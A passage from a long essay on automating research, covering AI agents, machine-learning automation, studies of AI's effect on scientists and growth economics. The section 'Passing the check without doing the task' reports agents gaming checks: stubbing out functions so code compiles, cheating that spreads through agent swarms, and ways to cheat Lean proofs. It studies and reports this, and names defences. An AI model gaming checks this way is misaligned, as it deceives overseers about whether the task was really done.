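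Defenders of fixed thresholds think this is a reason for stricter rules rather than a return to case-by-case judgement. John Ioannidis, whose work did much to publicise the problem of false findings, argued in 2019 that without a rule set in advance, researchers could interpret almost any result as support for their views. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found some support for strict rules in large heart-disease trials funded by one US agency. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, including the standard of ordinary care, but the drop is hard to explain without registration. A fixed threshold seems to work tolerably well when researchers have to commit to one test before seeing the data.

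### Passing the check without doing the task

AI agents also find ways to pass a check without doing the work it is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. During the Bun rewrite, the agents' first goal was to make the code compile, and some did so by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The test suite would have caught any empty function that a test used anyway. Drug companies had a similar problem with laboratory tests that poorly predicted results in patients, but unlike a drug compound, an agent can look for loopholes in the test.

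Agents may cheat more when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated on their own, 94% cheated after seeing a check accept a teammate's cheat. Seeing the check reject the cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, so the results are unlikely to come from choosing a convenient analysis. Cheating may still be rarer in ordinary projects than in experiments designed to study it.

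The case for making many cheap attempts is weaker when agents can exploit the check. A check that passes 5% of honest mistakes may pass nearly all the answers from agents that have found its weakness. Once one agent finds it, others may copy the method, and running more agents then produces more bad answers that pass.

Lean leaves less room for cheating because its kernel checks every step of a proof. An agent can still prove an easier theorem than the one people wanted, or add an axiom that assumes the answer. A person can prevent the first by writing the formal statement before the agent starts, and software can reject any axiom that isn't on an approved list. Programmers can also limit cheating by hiding some of their tests from agents, but hidden tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

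## Replacing hand design in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers decide what a program should look for in its data, which examples it should learn from, how to arrange its parts, and what values to give dozens of training settings. Since about 2012 they have handed many of these decisions to machines, which makes their field the closest precedent for AI that does AI research. The field suits automation because a computer can often score a new model within minutes by testing it on data the model hasn't seen.

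### Learned features

A digital photograph is a grid of brightness values, and a program that compares those values directly fails when an object moves or the light changes. Until 2012, most researchers dealt with this by designing features, measurements that stay roughly the same under such changes. David Lowe's SIFT (1999), a very popular set, divides a small patch of the image into 16 squares and records how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each, giving 128 numbers. A program then learned which combinations of features went with which objects, but it could use only the features people had designed.

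A convolutional neural network learns its features from labelled photographs. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image, and each filter gives a high value wherever the pixels match its pattern. Later layers apply more filters to the results. The filters start as random numbers. During training, a program calculates how changing each number would affect the network's errors, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce those errors. The first layer usually comes to detect edges, much as SIFT does, while later layers detect textures and parts of objects that nobody described to the program.

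In the annual ImageNet contest, programs trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. The winning error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network that had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, which used hand-designed features. The network was trained with some extra images, but without them its error rate was still only 16.4%. By 2015 the winner's error rate was 3.6%. Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student, had got about 5% wrong after practising the task.

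This was close to a controlled comparison, because the teams had the same photographs and the same deadline. But Yann LeCun had already used a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989. By 2012 researchers had far more photographs labelled by hand, and they had graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The Toronto network trained for five or six days on two gaming GPUs. Other teams could have bought the same chips, but a program with fixed features would have benefited much less from them.

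Researchers who had designed features now designed networks, and the next few winners of the contest differed mainly in how people had arranged the layers.

### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 after learning to imitate strong players from about 30 million positions in human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. David Silver and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). For any position, its network gives a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats these steps:

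1. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations. It spends more time on promising moves, which gives a better set of probabilities, π.
2. The program plays both sides until the game ends, then records the result z for each side as 1 or −1.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p. The first part is small when the network predicted the result well, and the second is small when it favoured the moves that the search preferred.

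Because the search usually picks better moves than the network alone, the network always has a slightly stronger player to copy.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it won a match against that version 100–0. A copy of the new network trained on human games played better at first and was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught network could beat it within a day.

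Dropping the human games explains only part of the improvement. Human designers also gave AlphaGo Zero a newer type of network and merged two networks into one. In the team's tests, each of these changes added about 600 points on the Elo scale, enough for the stronger side to win 97% of games. Self-play needs a fast and perfect simulator, which the rules of Go provide. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second, whereas the A-Lab needs hours for each experiment.

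### Searching for settings and network designs

Before training a network, someone has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Researchers used to do this mostly by trial and error. In 2012 Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams used Bayesian optimisation, the method that many self-driving laboratories now use, to choose nine settings for an image-recognition network. The network's error rate was 15%, compared with 18% using settings chosen by an expert.

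Neural architecture search extends this to the design of the network itself. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google published an influential version in 2016, which used reinforcement learning, as AlphaChip later did for chip layouts:

1. People define a search space, which lists the allowed choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer and which earlier layers feed into it.
2. A second network, the controller, writes out a design one choice at a time.
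3. A computer trains the design and measures its accuracy on images it hasn't seen.
4. The computer adjusts the controller so that choices in accurate designs become more likely, and the cycle starts again.
5. After thousands of designs, researchers train the best one for longer.

Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 designs. It used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or about 61 years on one GPU, and produced a network about as accurate as the best that people had designed. By 2018 other researchers had cut the search to less than a day on one GPU. They trained one large network that contained every design in the search space, then tested each design as a part of it.

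In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the search method contributed to the quality of the resulting networks. They picked network designs at random from the search space of DARTS, a leading method. Random search reached an error rate of 2.85% on a standard set of small images, against 2.76% for DARTS, and did slightly better than DARTS on a language task. Most of the quality apparently came from the search space, which people had filled with parts that already worked well.

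A search also can't find a design outside the space it searches. In 2017, when architecture searches were arranging filters for images and small memory units for text, eight researchers at Google proposed the transformer. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time, but a transformer compares all the words with each other at once, which makes much better use of GPUs. Large language models are still based on it. Later searches started from the transformer and found useful but smaller improvements.

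### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helps at first, because the computing power available to any one project is roughly fixed. But over a few decades, computing becomes thousands of times cheaper. Search and learning can use the extra power, while built-in knowledge tends to hinder progress.

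The roboticist Rodney Brooks (not the Brooks who wrote *No Silver Bullet*) replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that image recognition, one of Sutton's examples, relied on the human idea of sliding the same filter across the whole picture, which builds in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. He added that people also had to design a network for each problem and collect the data. In his view, human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the work.

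Later research favours Sutton on this example. In 2020 a Google team applied a transformer to images without most of the assumptions about images that are built into convolutional networks. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Brooks's broader point still holds, since people designed the transformer, collected the images and chose the objective. The transformer doesn't clearly support either side, since it came from human insight but succeeded largely because it could use more computing power than its rivals.

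### Better methods or more computing power

Error rates on ImageNet fell much faster after 2012 than before, but training also used far more computing. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing by measuring how much computing it takes to reach a fixed result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that matching the Toronto network took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. The most efficient network they tested, EfficientNet, started from a design found by an automated search, so architecture search contributed to this gain.

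Language models show a similar rate. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) cites two analyses that put the yearly gain since the 2019 model GPT-2 at about 1.6 to 1.7 times. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated nearly three times, with a wide margin of error. These figures show steady improvement but no clear acceleration as automation spread. No comparable figure exists for the years when people designed features by hand, so nobody can say whether methods improved faster once networks learned their own features.

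Learned features let researchers use much more computing power to get better results, so it is also slightly misleading to ask whether automation or computing power deserves the credit.

Automated search may miss some of the most valuable ideas. METR cites a 2025 finding that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the transformer. Searches usually test ideas on small models to save money, and these innovations may show little advantage at that scale.

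### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

Language models removed one limit on automated search, because they can rewrite a program instead of choosing from a list. To use AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, people supply a working program and a second program that scores any version of it. Google's Gemini models suggest changes, the scoring program evaluates the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

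Google found that a new rule from AlphaEvolve for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the time to train Gemini by 1%. Optimising such a routine took days instead of weeks of engineers' time. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it hardly changes how soon a better model arrives.

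### Karpathy's overnight agent

In March 2026 Karpathy, by then a prominent AI researcher, tried a similar approach on his own program for training a small language model to the level of GPT-2. He had already spent months tuning it by hand, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. His "autoresearch" setup gave an AI coding agent 630 lines of code, five minutes for each training run and a single score for how well the model predicted new text. The agent edited the code, trained the model, kept the change if the score improved, and tried again.

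In one night the agent found settings that Karpathy had missed. Over two days it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that applying them to a larger model cut its training time by 11%. According to VentureBeat, the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of the changes fixed plain oversights, such as a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention spread too widely, which Schmid mentions in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. He also notes that this was not a controlled study.

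In the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), one human decision saved more time than all 20 of the agent's changes, which saved 11%. Earlier that month, Karpathy and a contributor had switched to a different set of training text, and the time fell 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Automation also contributed to this gain, because Nvidia had used an automated search to choose the mixture of text.

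Critics said that Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, the existing field of automated tuning and design. He replied that the older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested the two approaches on his own task. The older algorithms could adjust only 14 settings, within ranges that people had chosen, while some agents could edit the code freely. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time and three attempts. Lower scores are better, and Karpathy's original settings scored about 0.991:

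| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Small language model adjusting the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a tuning algorithm from 2011 | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 combined with an older algorithm | 0.9739 |

Claude and TPE effectively tied, since the difference between them was far smaller than the variation between attempts. The combination did best, probably because the older algorithm systematically tracks which settings have worked, while the language model adds general knowledge about training networks. Claude Opus 4.6 is several generations old, so a current model might well beat TPE on its own.

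### Whether agents find new ideas

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible has a longer history. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Only four were credited to an AI agent, each jointly with a person. METR rated those four as shallow or moderate improvements, though many recent human records were no deeper. One human record introduced Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights, which developers of much larger models later adopted.

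In another version of the contest, entrants try to reach a target score in the fewest training steps. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents run about 10,000 experiments over two weeks. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. It relied heavily on methods people were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the starting point.

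Stronger models later did well without internet access. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the best of 18 models, Claude Fable 5, reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in under nine days. That closed 82% of the gap to the human record, which had by then fallen to 2,600. The successful ingredients all resembled published ones, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, but the best ones ran more careful experiments, repeating borderline results and retesting old ideas after the program had changed.

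Agents may be better value than people only for the first few improvements. *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) estimated that a 1% speedup in the contest costs about $2,500 in human labour. Agents made more progress than people on the same budget only up to a limit, which ranged from zero to $3,000 depending on the model. The test used models from before July 2026, and METR thought its setup spent too much on experiments.

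### TasteVal

Agents that edit and run their own code may succeed because they program well rather than because they choose good experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a test designed to separate the two. It has eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and training small language models. The AI system under test only describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every attempt, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU.

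Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI laboratories, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help in choosing experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison. The compute multiplier works like the acceleration factor for self-driving laboratories, but it counts hours of computing instead of experiments. If the expert used 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2.

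Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore used experiment compute more efficiently than the best expert on a typical problem, though the size of its lead is uncertain. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025. Final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both can be true if gains become harder to find late in an attempt. An expert may spend the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead can pass the expert's final score in half the time.

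The models mostly tuned and combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no newly invented components. But it found none in the experts' submissions either, so the short time limit may explain this as much as a lack of originality does. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

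TasteVal's problems are also better defined than most AI research, because each has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was harder for the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. Researchers at AI companies often have to devise their own measure of progress and run many experiments at once on far more than one GPU. They also have to decide which problems are worth solving, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn chose all eight in advance.

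## Measured effects of automation on researchers

FORTRAN, Phred and AlphaGo Zero are famous because they worked. Few people now remember the slow "automatic programming" systems that came before FORTRAN. A history built from famous cases therefore tends to overstate how much automation usually helps.

Suppose 100 laboratories each automate a step. Their output rises by 5% on average, and the gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The five most successful laboratories would gain about 45% on average, so if historians write only about those five, automation will look nine times as useful as it was. Big disappointments, such as mass screening for drugs, also attract attention, but machines that made little difference rarely do.

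Studies that follow everyone in a field avoid this problem, but they need a comparison group of researchers who didn't have the automated step. Researchers mostly choose their own tools, and if the most ambitious ones buy a new machine first, they would probably have published more than their colleagues even without it. A machine that arrived unexpectedly, for reasons unrelated to research, therefore allows a better comparison.

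### Kinect and motion sensing

In November 2010, Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 accessory for its Xbox games console that let people play games by moving their bodies. To do this, it had to track them in three dimensions. Engineers who wanted a computer to follow movement had previously written their own software to estimate depth from flat pictures. Some used 3D cameras costing $10,000 to $20,000, but these gave coarse images, and researchers still had to write code to clean up the data and fill in missing parts. The Kinect did enough of this work that a novice could use its output, although it performed poorly in bright sunlight.

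Microsoft didn't intend the Kinect for research. On launch day, an electronics company offered a prize for software that would let other devices use the Kinect, and Microsoft responded that it would work with law enforcement to prevent tampering. A Spanish student who didn't own an Xbox won the prize a week later, and Microsoft soon dropped its objections.

*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) used this surprise to measure the effect of automation through difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in one group after an event and subtracts the change over the same years in a similar group that the event didn't affect. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general fall in publishing, cancels out.

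The study used computer science and electrical engineering papers from the four years before and the four years after the launch. Its sample included 12,549 researchers who had already published on motion sensing and 9,590 who took it up only after the launch. The study compared each group with other researchers who had published about as much before the launch, on a similar range of topics and with a similar number of coauthors. Software sorted the papers into about 50 topics a year, based on the words in their abstracts.

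| Group | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Estimated effect on papers | Estimated effect on topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in motion sensing | 1.18 | 1.25 | +9% | +8% |
| Comparison group | 1.21 | 1.15 | | |
| New to motion sensing | 1.07 | 1.68 | +65% | +65% |
| Comparison group | 1.09 | 1.02 | | |

Automation took over tasks that had required the specialists' expertise, but it didn't put them out of work. They published slightly more, and those who had concentrated most on motion sensing broadened their research the most. One adapted computer-vision methods to diagnosing malaria. One newcomer, a sound-wave researcher, began using audio and video together to detect seizures in infants.

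The topic figures count a topic again each time a researcher returns to it, so they partly reflect the larger number of papers. The number of different topics rose by 5% for specialists and 43% for newcomers, less than the number of papers did.

The large effect on newcomers is also less reliable than the small effect on specialists. Furman and Teodoridis counted people as newcomers if they first published on motion sensing after the launch. Someone who wrote ten papers in those years had more chances to include one on motion sensing than someone who wrote two, so the group probably contains many people who were becoming more productive anyway. They had also, by definition, taken up a new subject. Leaving out their motion-sensing papers cuts the gain in output to 36% but doesn't change who is in the group. The specialists qualified through papers they wrote before the launch, so their 9%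 doesn't have this problem.

Price and publicity may also explain part of the effect. Furman and Teodoridis think the low price mattered little to laboratories already working on motion sensing, but accept that it may have encouraged others to experiment. Both richer and poorer institutions increased their output of highly cited papers, which suggests that price wasn't the main reason.

The study counted publications, which are an imperfect measure of progress. A cheap new sensor makes it easy to write papers about what it can do, and each of these counts as much as a paper that solves an old problem. Weighting papers by citations gave similar results, so the extra papers weren't simply ones that nobody read. But the citation data ended in 2014, and the study didn't measure whether computers had become better at following movement.

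### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of AI and scientists' output, covering 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, from early machine learning to current chatbots, and it identified about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Early-career scientists who used AI became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

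These differences are much too large to be the effect of AI alone. Hao and colleagues classified scientists by whether they had ever published a paper that used AI, which again favours people who publish a lot. If each paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with two papers would have a 2% chance of counting as an AI user, while one with 50 papers would have about a 40% chance. Scientists in large, well-funded groups may also find it easier to adopt AI and to publish. AI users' advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

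Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues estimated in 2025 that scientists posted 36% to 60% more preprints after they started using language models, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). The estimate is disputed because they dated each scientist's first use to the first month in which software judged one of the scientist's abstracts to be AI-assisted. A month with five papers is more likely to contain such an abstract than a month with one. The months before it contain none by definition, so they tend to be months in which the scientist posted little. This can create a large apparent rise in output after adoption even if nothing has changed.

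Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, repeated the analysis and found an increase of about 43%. When they replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", the increase was about 45%, and when they marked papers at random, it was about 35%. The original method gave an increase of about 12% even in data from before ChatGPT existed. These results show that the method can't detect an effect of language models, not that there is no effect. A reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), maintains that a positive association remains after accounting for this problem.

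The finding that AI research covers a narrower range of topics doesn't depend on who publishes most. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field and measured how far each set extended from its centre. The AI sets extended 4.63% less far. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, so researchers seemed to concentrate on popular results without building on each other's work.

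Researchers can each diversify while their field becomes more concentrated, so this finding and the Kinect study's finding that researchers broadened their work can both be true. Furman and Teodoridis measured the range of each person's topics in the Kinect study, while Hao and colleagues measured the range of many people's papers together. If ten engineers each work on a different topic and all of them add motion sensing, each has doubled their number of topics, but the group has gone only from ten topics to eleven, and half of its work may now be on motion sensing.

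The Kinect also differs from most AI tools in that it collects new data wherever someone points it, while they need a lot of existing data. Hao and colleagues found that AI research was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and that an area's popularity and funding explained almost none of the pattern. They suggest that AI could widen science more if it helped researchers make new observations as well as analyse old ones.

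Most of the papers in Hao and colleagues' data predate large language models, and more capable AI might have a different effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages incremental research, because it makes work in familiar areas easier, while highly capable AI leads scientists to explore.

Early evidence from the newer systems also points towards narrowing. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that the range of ideas in 39 million papers shrank after ChatGPT's release. Evans also worked on Hao and colleagues' study, so this isn't independent confirmation, and other changes since 2022 could have contributed.

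The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found is small, and it is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a change in science over time. Science as a whole becomes narrower only if scientists write AI papers in place of more unusual projects, rather than in addition to their other work.

### Time saved and new work

Publication records don't show how scientists spend their time, so researchers have also asked scientists directly. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that using AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. If they did 40 hours of work in 33 hours, that would be a speedup of about 1.2 times.

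Some of the time saved goes into checking what the AI produced. Mihai Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it saves a little over five.

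About 44% of the scientists also said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A longer backlog isn't necessarily a sign of progress. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't assess how good the hypotheses were, though he suspected many were worth considering. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

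Google sells AI to scientists, so it has an interest in reporting large time savings, although the findings about the backlog and the work of checking are less flattering to its products. The scientists came from online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users. They also estimated their own time savings, and people often can't tell how long a task would have taken without a tool.

OpenAI has a similar interest in its own study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. This fits the survey, because help with reading and writing doesn't make experiments faster. Of the scientists OpenAI surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is a prediction rather than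 a measured effect.

Automating experiments can also create work. *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour* (Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues, 2023) used observation, interviews and a survey to study synthetic biology, a field that redesigns living things. Laboratories in this field use robots to handle large numbers of samples and machine learning to analyse the results. Automation increased the amount and variety of scientists' routine work, although they had hoped it would free them from such work.

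Researchers had to prepare, supervise and repair the robots, and teach them experiments that people used to do by hand. Ribeiro explains in *When AI complicates our work instead of simplifying it* that robots also let researchers test more hypotheses and more small variations of each experiment. The extra experiments produced extra data, which someone had to check, standardize and share. Managers often didn't notice this work because they spent less time in the laboratory.

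The robots may still have been worth having, since the laboratories could run many more experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't measure whether results came sooner, but their study shows why a robot can save a laboratory less time overall than it saves on one task.

MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a widely cited 2024 paper that reported large gains from AI in materials discovery, so the paper is not evidence either way.

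### From researchers to whole fields

Studies like the one on Kinect can show that automation changed what particular researchers produced, and when. They are much worse at showing what happened to a whole field, because they measure differences between groups of researchers, and any effect common to both groups cancels out. If the Kinect had led to a discovery that helped all engineers equally, that benefit would not have appeared in the results. The method would also have underestimated the gain if the comparison group benefited even slightly from software and ideas that Kinect users shared.

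The method can also find a gain where the field has none. If a conference has room for 100 papers and a new tool raises its users' share from 50 to 60, everyone else's share falls from 50 to 40. The users' output has risen by 20% and the others' has fallen by 20%, so the method shows a relative gain of 50%, but the conference still publishes 100 papers. Researchers also compete for limited grants and jobs. Output did fall in both of the Kinect study's comparison groups, although incomplete data for 2014 accounts for some of the decline.

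Randomised experiments, including trials of AI coding tools, avoid the bias that arises when researchers choose for themselves whether to use a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large one, covering 31,020 preprints. In 2024, the team chose half of the preprints at random and emailed their authors AI-written feedback. Those authors posted 12.55% more revisions over the next month than the rest, or about one extra revision for every 200 papers. Random assignment makes it likely that the emails caused the increase, though some authors may have revised simply because an email reminded them of their paper. The experiment doesn't show whether the revised papers were better or whether other researchers learned anything sooner.

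Nobody can randomly assign automation to whole fields, and few fields are similar enough to compare. Comparing fields that automated at different times would also require a measure of progress other than papers, such as the accuracy of weather forecasts or the number of new medicines. Most sciences have no such measure, which is largely why these studies count publications.

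## Why a faster step may not mean faster progress

Studies that count researchers' papers can't measure how a gain affects a whole field. Economists have tried to estimate such effects for whole economies, using models that combine many tasks into one measure of output. These models predict how much a gain in one task adds to the total, and economists can fit them to decades of records.

### How economists combine tasks

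The total gain depends on how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For two equally important tasks, done in quantities X₁ and X₂, the standard formula for output is

Y = (½X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to Y = 1/(½/X₁ + ½/X₂). Suppose both quantities start at 1, so output is 1. Making the first task ten times more productive raises output to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82, which is also what Amdahl's law gives if half of a project becomes ten times faster. Even an infinite gain would only double output. Other values of σ give very different results:

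| σ | Output after a tenfold gain in one task | Output after an infinite gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |

The scarcer of two tasks limits output when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. Economists call each necessary task in this case a weak link. If σ is above 1, enough of one task can replace the other entirely.

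In a laboratory, the two tasks might be choosing experiments and running them. If every result takes one good choice and one run, σ is close to 0, and extra choices wait in a queue. σ is higher if better choices reduce the number of runs, as they can with Bayesian optimisation, but someone still has to run the remaining experiments. σ would be above 1 only if the laboratory could make discoveries without running any experiments, perhaps by simulating them. Choosing can also be the weak link. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

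The figures in the table assume that nobody changes tasks. With σ at 0.5, an infinite gain in the productivity of choosing experiments would double output. If the people who used to choose experiments also helped to run them instead, and doubled the number of runs, output would quadruple. But if software made choosing ten times more productive and created so much checking that the laboratory ran half as many experiments, output would fall by about 5%.

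### How much past growth came from automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used this approach to estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth. They studied growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. It averaged 1.2% a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023.

The model has a fixed set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Companies switch a task to machines once that becomes cheaper. People and machines each improve at their own rate, and a third term covers everything else, such as better products.

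To use the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, such as installing windshields in car factories. Each had to be something that people could do and that the industry already did in 1950. The tool then estimated how far companies had automated each task in different years. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

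Jones and Tonetti also assumed that the tasks companies automate next use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking. Early computing fits the assumption, since programmers accounted for much of its cost. But companies may also automate some cheap tasks first because they are simple, and nobody has yet tested the assumption across the economy.

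The calculation relies on the fact that when machines take over a task, workers can concentrate on the tasks that are left. This raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. With σ at 0.3, the effect is worth 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. The matching measure of labour productivity grew by only 2.3% a year, so better workers and "everything else" together added nothing. Machines must therefore have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Machines and other capital received 35% of income on average, which gives

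productivity growth ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2% a year

In this model, switching a task to a machine adds nothing at first, because companies switch when the machine costs the same as a person. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Computer weather forecasts followed this pattern and were at first no better than those made by hand. A study that measured output soon after the switch would have missed the benefit.

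Jones and Tonetti then calculated that if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the other two-thirds would have limited output. On this account, most growth came from moving work from people to machines, which improve faster.

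The 87% figure depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5. The 134% figure would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The estimates from Deep Research matter even more. If automation was half as fast as the tool reported, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation contributed much. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the measurement many times to see how much the answers vary.

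If they are right, automation drove growth without raising its rate. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that many of these inventions also automated part of research, for example through better instruments. The one exception was in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when US output per hour briefly grew by roughly 3% a year, according to Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026).

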